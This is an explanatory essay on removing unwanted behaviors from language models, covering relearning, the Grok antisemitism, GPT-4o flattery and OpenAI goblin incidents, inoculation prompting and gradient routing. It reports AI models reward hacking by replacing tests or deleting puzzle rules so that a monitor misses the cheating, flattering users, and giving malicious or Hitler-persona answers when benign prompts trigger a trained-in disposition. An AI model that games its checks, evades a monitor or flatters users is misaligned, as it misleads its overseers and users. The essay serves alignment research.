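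None of these measures involves retraining the repaired model. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they state in a version with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The study therefore shows that the fixes carry over to new situations, but not that they survive further training.

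The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model, and 74% of their methods trained the target model on its own outputs. Nearly all the methods for reducing how often models give in to users trained the model on its own better answers. This suggests that the models could already behave well and had to learn to do it more often. In a separate experiment, training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples brought its alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

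### Does evidence about knowledge apply to dispositions?

The explanation for the Korean result also applies to behaviors other than languages. Any method that corrects an existing model starts from the weights that produced the unwanted behavior, and it may change them only as much as the outputs require. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a few training steps largely undid a disposition to refuse. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which safe behavior that a model had lost in fine-tuning could be restored, so the fine-tuning had probably suppressed it without erasing it.

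However, a model needs to store much less for a disposition than for a language. Learning Korean takes a great deal of text, but every chat model can already ask questions. In the earlier calculation, the machinery m for asking a question is therefore 10 even in a model that never had the habit. Training the habit in raises the gate g from 0 to 1, and training it away returns g to 0. The model is then exactly as it was before, so the habit is erased by the standard used here. Bringing it back would take one training step, the same as teaching it to a model that never had it.

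A disposition may therefore be easy to suppress and equally easy to bring back. UNDO wouldn't change this, because an AI travel agent still needs to ask for dates. The repaired copy would have to learn to ask questions again, and the habit would then be easy to bring back.

Training could also stop the habit by adding a brake, k, like the neurons that suppress knowledge in *Erase or Hide?*. The strength is then s = g·m − k, and with g = 1, m = 10 and k = 10 the output is again zero. This model also needs only one step to relearn the habit, so a relearning test can't distinguish it from the other two. But if unrelated training weakens the brake, the habit returns without anyone teaching it. This might be why the reasoning problems made He and colleagues' model follow hints more often. To look for such a brake, an owner could train a copy of the model on harmless data and check whether the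 habit comes back.

For simple habits, the differences between knowledge and dispositions seem to matter more than the similarities. A scaffold's procedure may be closer to knowledge, because a small model doesn't know the 55 steps of an insurance flowchart until someone trains them in. If the model's owner suppressed this procedure, it would probably return faster than a new model could learn it, as Korean did. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction by measuring relearning of a behavior that came from a prompt or scaffold.

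### When suppression is enough

Suppressing a behavior is usually enough if only the owner can train the model and an occasional lapse does little harm. The owner should test for the old behavior after every later round of training, even training on unrelated subjects. A company that retrains its booking agent whenever the booking procedure changes could add this test to its routine checks.

If customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, the owner can't run that test for them. Their harmless training might bring the behavior back, so before releasing the model, the owner should at least fine-tune it on several kinds of harmless data and check whether the behavior returns. A method such as PEARL may be worth the extra work here.

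Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model helps against someone who deliberately wants the behavior back, if that knowledge would be hard to get elsewhere. Erasing a disposition helps much less, because a person with the weights can train the same disposition into a model that never had it. Against such a person, the owner has to restrict access to the weights or remove the knowledge that makes the disposition dangerous.

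## What happened when companies had to remove an unwanted behavior from a product?

The experiments described so far used models that researchers had altered on purpose. Companies have also had to remove unwanted behaviors from chatbots that millions of people were using. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. In July 2025, xAI deleted instructions that it blamed for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. In 2026, OpenAI tried to stop its models from mentioning goblins. Most of what outsiders know about the causes of these behaviors comes from the companies.

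### Grok and the deleted instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the program around the model, describing the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's input. Dataconomy reports that these included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". The second instruction would push Grok towards a hateful reply to a hateful post.

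The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. The company then deleted the code, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt. Grok's account returned on Saturday, July 12, four days after the posts.

If xAI is right about the cause, deleting the instructions was a complete fix, because the behavior had never been trained into the weights. But on the day of the apology, Musk gave a different explanation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes him saying he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to do better.

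Both explanations could be partly right. An instruction to match a post's tone doesn't mention Hitler, so the praise for him must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also considers training a likely contributor. She also points to another instruction, added by xAI over the July 4 weekend, that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI could separate these causes by running the same model on the same posts with and without each instruction.

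The name "MechaHitler" also reappeared after the instructions were deleted. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the newer Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme about the earlier posts and gave that name. xAI had to change the prompts again, because deleting the old instructions didn't remove what people had written about the incident.

### GPT-4o and the return to an earlier version

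The flattery problem in GPT-4o came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favors the frank answer. But if the two scores count equally, training favors the flattering answer, which averages 0.75 to the frank answer's 0.70.

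OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began switching users back to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

Rolling back to an earlier version removes everything the update put into the weights, just as subtracting the whole weight change would. OpenAI therefore didn't need to know which part of the training had caused the flattery. This was a great advantage because the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. But users also lost the improvements OpenAI had wanted to make, including better use of memory and more recent data.

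OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, since some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly" off. But it had no specific test for flattery before release, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

A rollback also can't make a model better than it was before the update. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would still change its training methods and system prompts to reduce flattery further.

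### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's models had also picked up a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was harder to recognize as a fault because one such metaphor is harmless and may even be charming. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A person can identify a tic only by comparing many answers or noticing the repetition in a long conversation.

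OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the unwanted behavior to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so the company was checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the release, the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

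The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who saw the word in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI compared answers by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" option added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published part of the prompt doesn't mention goblins.

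Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per answer were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This led OpenAI to suspect the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. In that training, a model wrote several answers to the same task, and reward signals scored them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers containing either word higher.

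Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks had more to do with goblins. It doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. But if playful answers get higher rewards and many of them mention goblins, training still makes the model more likely to mention goblins.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers generated without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

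A general rise in the word's logit would have this effect. If "goblin" had a probability of 1 in 1,000 with the Nerdy prompt and 1 in 100,000 without it, a logit rise of 1.1 would roughly triple both, to about 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100,000. The word would still be much more common with the prompt, but it would also appear more often without it. OpenAI didn't report logits, so this is only one possible mechanism.

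OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, but other training data could have raised both rates. A stronger test would be to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and count its mentions of goblins.

### How the habit fed on its own output

Other training data probably contributed later, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples. If a rewarded answer that mentions a goblin becomes one of these examples, the next model can learn to use the word more often and produce more such answers for future training. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

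This loop resembles accidental context distillation, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the Nerdy prompt with the answers it reused. If it left the prompt out, it was training the prompt's effects into the model's default behavior. Even if it kept the prompt, the results from reinforcement learning suggest the habit could still have spread.

In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and the creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4's answers. This could remove at most about two thirds of the "goblin" mentions, because the rest came from answers generated without the Nerdy prompt. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored the creature words and filtered out examples containing them.

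These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

### An instruction against goblins

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It allowed exceptions when the creature was clearly relevant to the user's request. The prohibition appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

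OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the prohibition, for users who wanted the goblins back. The company evidently expected them to return without the instruction, so it was using the instruction to suppress the behavior rather than remove it.

Outside evidence also suggests that the habit was in the model's weights. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service where people compare models. Arena had plotted the use of creature words across OpenAI's models, and said that it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction against goblins and was seeing the model "run free". But the post also describes about an hour of asking OpenAI's models short, single questions, which never produced a goblin, with or without the Codex prompt. A brief audit could easily have missed a habit that was obvious across large numbers of conversations.

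Some users still saw goblins after OpenAI had announced its fixes. In May 2026, a writer at TidBITS was having a long conversation with ChatGPT about a presentation when it began to mention a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "file-format goblin". He added "don't mention goblins!" to his standing instructions. One user's experience doesn't show how common the problem was, but it fits what is known about the fixes. The instruction in Codex didn't change the model, and the cleaned training data could only help models trained later.

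It is not publicly clear whether those later models still needed the instruction. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) says that GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, 2026. OpenAI's report on the goblins came out before that and gives no results for a model trained on the filtered data. To find out whether the retraining worked, OpenAI could run a newer model without the instruction and count the creature words in its answers.

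### Speed and side effects

The three fixes differed in speed and in what else the company gave up:

| | Grok | GPT-4o | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, according to the company | Instructions in the input | Rewards in one update | A reward and reused training data |
| Main fix | Delete the instructions | Return to the previous version | Change the training of later models |
| Time | Bot offline after 16 hours, back after four days | About five days from first release to full rollback | About four months from the first check to retiring Nerdy, longer for new models |
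| What else was lost | Grok's replies while it was offline | The update's improvements | The Nerdy personality and some training examples |

A company can delete text within minutes once it knows which text to delete, and it can restore an earlier model within a day if it has kept a good one. Retraining is slowest because it helps only when the next model is ready. The times in the table include how long each company took to notice the problem and find its cause, as well as to fix it.

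OpenAI couldn't have solved the goblin problem with a quick rollback. GPT-5.4 had the habit too, and the first clear rise came with GPT-5.1, so going back to a version from before that rise would have meant giving up several generations of improvements. With GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and still had an acceptable earlier version. A habit that grows slowly is harder to remove partly because the last acceptable version gets older.

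These cases don't show that any of the methods erased a behavior from a model that had learned it. Deleting Grok's instructions didn't change its weights, and OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o with an earlier version. For a longer-term fix to the goblins, OpenAI trained later models differently. None of the companies' accounts describes a relearning test.

The goblins were also unusually easy to trace once OpenAI started looking, because it could search for a few words and could filter the training data the same way. Flattery can't be found by searching for particular words, so a company that wanted to filter it out would first need a reliable way to recognize a flattering answer.

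## Can training be arranged so that the behavior stays removable?

OpenAI's goblins were hard to remove partly because nobody had planned to remove them. A developer who thinks she may later want to remove a behavior can prepare before training. She can store the behavior in a separate file, tie it to a cue she later leaves out, or confine it to weights she can delete. She can also keep everything she would need to retrain the model without the behavior.

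### Keeping the behavior in its own file

If the habit of ending replies with a question exists only in a LoRA adapter, the owner can remove it by detaching the adapter, because the original model never had the habit. Storing behaviors in separate modules also takes little space. In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) added seven behaviors to a model with 1.5 billion weights, using small modules that correct the activations at a few layers. The modules took up about 33 megabytes in total, whereas seven full copies of the model would need about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each module has a strength setting that the owner can change while the model runs. An owner can also scale a LoRA adapter up or down if she has kept it separate, although Ekin and colleagues say that changes to the weights don't offer such graded control.

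Developers often merge an adapter into the weights so that the model runs without extra computation. Merging alone does little harm if the developer keeps the adapter file, because she can subtract the adapter again. Subtracting it becomes a problem once she trains the merged model further. Suppose a single weight is 2 in the original model and the adapter adds 3, which makes it 5. A later task needs the weight to be 6, so training adds 1. If the developer then subtracts the adapter, the weight falls to 3 and the later task fails, because the later training added only what the adapter had not already supplied. Without the adapter, training would have added 4.

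This can also happen without merging if the developer trains a second adapter while the first is attached. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) avoids this by training a separate adapter for each subject on the same frozen model. Adding an adapter then leaves the others unchanged, but no adapter can build on what another has learned. An adapter may also be too small for some behaviors, as Dennis and colleagues reported for multi-step procedures.

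### Tying the behavior to a cue

A separate adapter doesn't help when the same training examples show a behavior the developer wants and one she doesn't, because the adapter learns both. Inoculation prompting is meant for this case. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior to each training example, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

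Inoculation prompting is roughly the reverse of context distillation, where the weights must compensate for a missing prompt. In inoculation prompting, the prompt already produces much of the behavior, which leaves less for training to change. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the logit of the next token in the training text is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives the first token of a closing question a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8. If an instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, one sixteenth as strong.

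Experiments with different prompts support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing the unwanted behavior stopped working when the description was removed from an otherwise similar prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the behavior before training. In four of the five cases they tested, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt brought out the behavior, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

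Wichers and colleagues also trained a model entirely on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. Presumably it learned to follow instructions and write proper code from the bad examples without learning to cheat.

The method is sensitive to the wording of the instruction, though. For a model that learned to agree with users about math, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

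Even when training stops a model from giving a bad answer, the model may not give a good one. Developers want a model that no longer flatters users to correct their false claims, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely did so.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on commercial models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites the company's risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work in which the method only partly prevented reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). Results from reinforcement learning experiments vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on nearly every problem with the training prompt and almost never without it.

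### When the behavior comes back without its cue

A model that behaves well without the training prompt may still have learned the behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed fine without a prompt, but it gave malicious answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". One of the most effective prompts included instructions to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post, much like the instructions xAI deleted from Grok. The original GPT-4.1 didn't become malicious under these prompts, so the training had left a tendency in the weights that the prompts could trigger.

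In another experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples gave answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. A model trained normally said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked without a prompt, seven of them said they were Hitler in at most 1% of answers, while inoculation failed completely in one. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the successfully inoculated models. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the name back in up to 90% of answers in some models, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back in a substantial share. With a different inoculation prompt, the behavior returned only under very similar wording, so it is hard to predict how large the problem will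 be.

Results were better when a model trained on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. When it had written those answers itself, it gave malicious answers to other questions only under the exact training prompt, and did so 11.6% of the time. The rate was 21.6% after training on another model's answers. But self-written answers didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

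Part of the apparent success of inoculation prompting may come from using the same prompt throughout training, rather than from asking for the bad behavior. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that an irrelevant but constant prompt sometimes suppressed traits too. The model can learn to associate everything in the training data with whatever text always accompanies it, so a fixed inoculation prompt sometimes suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back more of the unwanted one.

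In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on clean examples, which show only the wanted behavior. Clean examples were 5% of the data, repeated until they made up a quarter of the training. They were paired with many different prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behavior, including some that forbade it. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In each of six set-ups, the unwanted behavior appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behavior. The unwanted behavior still appeared under unrelated prompts more often than in models trained only on clean data.

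When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed some bad examples in with the clean ones, leakage rose considerably. Giving the inoculation prompt to some good examples made little difference. If a developer isn't sure about an example, it is therefore safer to inoculate it.

They also trained models to show the unwanted behavior mainly when the instruction included a password. Even the most effective wrong password brought out much less of the behavior than the right one. A company could then delete the password from customers' messages before they reach the model. This would let the company control the behavior, but the behavior would remain in the weights, and anyone who can retrain the model may be able to get around the password.

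### A temporary adapter instead of a prompt

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter. They train one LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterward they discard the first adapter. The method deliberately uses the effect that causes trouble after a merge. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it, and any of the trait the second does learn may work only with the first attached.

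An inoculation adapter doesn't require a prompt that can produce the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French.

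Riché and colleagues also looked for unexpected triggers in three set-ups where inoculation prompts had created them, and found no new ones with the basic version of the adapter. An automated search didn't find any either, which they consider weak evidence. An adapter with random weights didn't suppress the trait, so attaching an arbitrary adapter during training isn't enough. But across nine set-ups, the basic version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, and the variants that kept more also brought back some of the triggers. The uncertainty is too large to say how much better the adapters are overall. Adding a steering vector during training and removing it afterwards works on the same principle, and did well in two of the three tests with traits that prompts couldn't produce.

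A developer could apply this idea to context distillation. If she might later drop one of a prompt's twenty rules, she could keep that rule in the student's input while training the other nineteen into its weights. Training would then put little pressure on the student to absorb that rule. None of these studies tried this, and the evidence on leaks is a reason to test the student under many other prompts.

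### Confining the behavior to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing controls which weights each training example can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced it as a set of masks on the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. A mask of 1 lets a signal through and a mask of 0 blocks it. In the simplest form, a developer divides the weights into a part to keep and a part she may want to remove, and marks each example with m = 1 if it shows the unwanted behavior and m = 0 otherwise:

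θ_keep ← θ_keep − η · (1 − m) · ∇L

θ_remove ← θ_remove − η · ∇L

Here η is the size of the training step and ∇L is the gradient for the weights being updated. An example that ends with a question would change only θ_remove. After training, the developer sets θ_remove to zero.

Labels are never perfect, and gradient routing seems to work better with imperfect labels than deleting the labelled examples does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to make the Spanish removable. Unlabelled Spanish examples could change any weight, but they mostly changed the ones reserved for Spanish. Those weights predicted Spanish well, so they presumably received most of the correction. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

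They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, removed its biology weights and retrained it on biology. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained normally:

| How the biology was removed | Text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving biology articles out of the training data | 85 million tokens |
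| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

A model trained with gradient routing was therefore about as resistant to relearning the material as a model never trained on it. Gradient routing needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several removable modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. One model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, each module always learned from text on its subject, and the shared weights learned from that text half the time. Letting the shared weights learn from it more often makes the model better at the subject but the module harder to separate.

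Deleting a module held up against retraining about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. The attacker in this test had only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that more would produce some ability in the subject, even in a model that had never seen it.

Both tests concern knowledge, and as with Korean, relearning speed is less informative about a disposition that any model can pick up quickly. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a habit. They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles to solve in code and rewarded it whenever its answer passed a test that the model had to copy out itself. The model could cheat by replacing the test, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the puzzle. A monitor could detect only the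 first of these.

When the researchers penalized the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. Gradient routing instead used the monitor to select which weights could learn from each answer, without changing the rewards. Answers in which the monitor detected cheating updated only a removable adapter. The model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers with the adapter attached, but removing it reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model without the adapter solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

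The model had no incentive to hide its cheating, because there was no penalty for getting caught. Ward and colleagues also had to train the model, without the removable adapter, on other programming problems where it couldn't cheat. Otherwise, training would not have directly improved the version they meant to use.

Gradient routing could harm a model's performance. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a related masking method made a model worse even before the reserved neurons were removed, and removing them did further damage. Developers also have to decide what to separate before training starts. The detectors that Ye, Lu and colleagues wrote for 28 behaviors could supply the labels for routing an absorbed scaffold's behaviors, but none of these studies tried this.

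### Training the model again without it

A developer who can't separate the behavior can retrain without it if she has kept the original prompt or flowchart, the training data and the model from before the training. To drop one rule, she deletes it from the prompt, has the teacher answer the training questions again and trains a new student. This is better than searching the old data for examples of the rule, because the search will miss some and may also remove unrelated data. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for dangerous biology that caught 98% of the target material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless.

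Deleting a rule removes a behavior only if the rule caused it. No rule caused the customer service agents' habit of asking one question at a time, and perhaps none caused the goblins. To remove such a habit, the developer has to filter the data or change the teacher, the model that writes the training conversations. She should also keep a copy of the teacher if she can, because a company may withdraw a commercial model.

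Rebuilding is cheap when the training was small and came last, as with the booking agent that Dennis and colleagues could retrain in under an hour. If other training followed, the developer has to repeat that too. For a behavior that entered in round k of n rounds, with costs c, the total is

c_k + c_(k+1) + … + c_n

If the rounds took 1, 2, 5 and 10 days, removing a habit taught in the first round would take 18 days of training. If the developer had taught the habit last, in the one-day round, removing it would take at most a day, and no training at all if she had saved the model just before that round. She could try to save time by adding the weight changes from the later rounds to the rebuilt model. But those changes were learned with the habit in place, just as the later task in the earlier example was learned with the adapter in place.

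Rebuilding is most expensive when the behavior came from the model's original training. A company that wanted versions with different knowledge would have to train each from scratch on different data. Roland and colleagues estimate that their modules cost a fifth as much as training five such models. With four modules, the owner can also choose any of 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own model. A cheaper alternative is to train one general model and specialize a copy for each subject, but the company then has to run several models, some of which may have few users.

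### Can a behavior be both robust and removable?

Developers often want a behavior to hold whatever the prompt says. A safety rule, for example, is of little use if a customer can cancel it with a sentence. To make the rule hold, a developer would train it under many prompts, but this may also make it harder for her to cancel the rule later with her own instructions.

This is an inference. In the closest evidence, varied wordings made traits spread beyond the training prompt, and habits trained close to a model's usual state persisted under other prompts in experiments by Zhao, Wu and colleagues. No-Context Anchoring could have a similar effect, since it rewards a student model for answering the same way with and without its old prompt. None of these studies trained one copy of a model under a single prompt and another under thousands, then compared how well an instruction stopped the behavior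 in each.

Training can also teach a model to drop a behavior when a prompt forbids it. The clean examples in *Don't Inoculate Everything* included prompts that forbade the unwanted behavior, and the models learned to leave it out. But the researchers already wanted to restrict that behavior, and they didn't try to make a single behavior both resistant to most prompts and easy to forbid.

The conflict matters less if the owner doesn't rely on prompts to remove the behavior. She could train a safety rule under thousands of prompts and keep it in a separate adapter. Customers who can only write prompts would then find the rule hard to cancel, and she could still remove it by detaching the adapter. If she gives customers the weights, though, they can detach the adapter as well.

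## How hard is it for people to unlearn an automatic habit?

People also turn instructions into habits when they practise a skill. Snell and colleagues compared context distillation to typing a friend's phone number so often that you no longer have to think about it. Psychologists have long studied how such automatic responses form and disappear. Their experiments show how a habit can seem to be gone when it isn't, though they can't show what happens inside a language model.

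### From a rule to a habit

In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson proposed an influential account of how verbal instructions become skills. A beginner remembers the instructions as facts and interprets them step by step. With practice, the person develops procedures that carry out the task directly. Steps that always follow one another merge, and the remembered facts become part of the procedure, so the person no longer has to recall them. Anderson called this knowledge compilation, by analogy with compiling a computer program into a form that a machine can run directly. Dennis and colleagues use the same comparison when they describe compiling flowcharts into a model.

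Suppose a friend's extension is 5501. A beginner calls her by applying a general rule, "recall the next digit and press that button", four times. With practice, the caller compiles these steps into one rule, "to call her, press 5, 5, 0, 1". This rule is faster but useless for calling anyone else. If her extension changes, the caller has to remember the new digits and also stop using the old rule.

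Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, measured how much practice it took to make a response automatic and then to reverse it. On each trial, a subject memorized four consonants and then watched 20 displays in quick succession, each showing two consonants for a fifth of a second. The subject then reported whether one of the memorized letters had appeared. Two of the four subjects always searched for letters from the first half of the alphabet (B to L) among letters from the second half (Q to Z). The other two did the opposite.

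The subjects detected just over half of the targets at first and around 90% after about 900 trials. For about the first 600 trials, they reported repeating the memorized letters to themselves, but later they only glanced at them. Letters from the half of the alphabet that contained the targets had apparently begun to catch their attention automatically.

After 2,100 trials, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the two halves and told the subjects about the change. The detection rate fell well below its level before any practice. The subjects went back to repeating the letters to themselves, and they needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% again, more than twice as many as the first time.

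Knowing the new rule didn't cancel the old habit. The subjects did worse than beginners, so the swap did more than make their practice useless. They probably did worse because the old targets still caught their attention when they were supposed to ignore them. They may also have learned to ignore the letters they now had to find, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also measured only how long four people took to learn the opposite response, so it doesn't show how much of the old one remained at the end.

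### Can people still describe what they do?

If practice builds the facts about a skill into a procedure, people might lose the ability to state those facts. Beilock and Carr tested this in 2001 by asking novice and expert golfers to write down how they had made their last putt. The novices listed about two more mechanical steps, such as placing their hands or swinging the club, than the experts did.

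Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, doubt that these descriptions show what the golfers had been thinking. Beilock and Carr had asked for enough detail that a friend could repeat the putt, so the golfers may have explained how to putt instead of remembering what they did. The golfers also wrote their descriptions after the putt, so they may have forgotten parts of it or filled the gaps with what their instructors had taught them.

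Arsal and colleagues asked 52 golfers to think aloud while they putted. The more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less skilled, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of their thoughts concerned the mechanics of putting. This is good evidence against the idea that experts putt without thinking. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they can't list all the steps of a movement, because a golfer can think a lot about slope and distance without knowing exactly what her wrists are doing.

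Describing a skill can temporarily make people worse at it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), more skilled golfers putted worse after describing their putting, while less skilled golfers were unaffected. Arsal and colleagues cite other experiments in which experienced golfers did worse when researchers told them to monitor one part of their stroke. But in another experiment, experts chose which flaw to correct, and their putting didn't suffer. Conscious attention may do less harm when people choose where to direct it.

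### Why a habit comes back after extinction

The usual way to remove a learned response from an animal is extinction. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming. After this apparent unlearning, the response can return in at least four ways. It often comes back after a rest (spontaneous recovery). If extinction took place in a different cage, the rat may start pressing again when it returns to the original one (renewal). A little free food can also restart the pressing (reinstatement). And if pressing earns food again, the rat usually relearns it faster than it learned it the first time (rapid reacquisition).

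The psychologist Mark Bouton argues that extinction mostly teaches the animal that pressing isn't rewarded in this place at this time, and that the old learning survives and competes with the new. Most researchers accept some version of this view. However, the return of a response shows only that some of the old learning survived. Extinction could have removed half of it and suppressed the rest.

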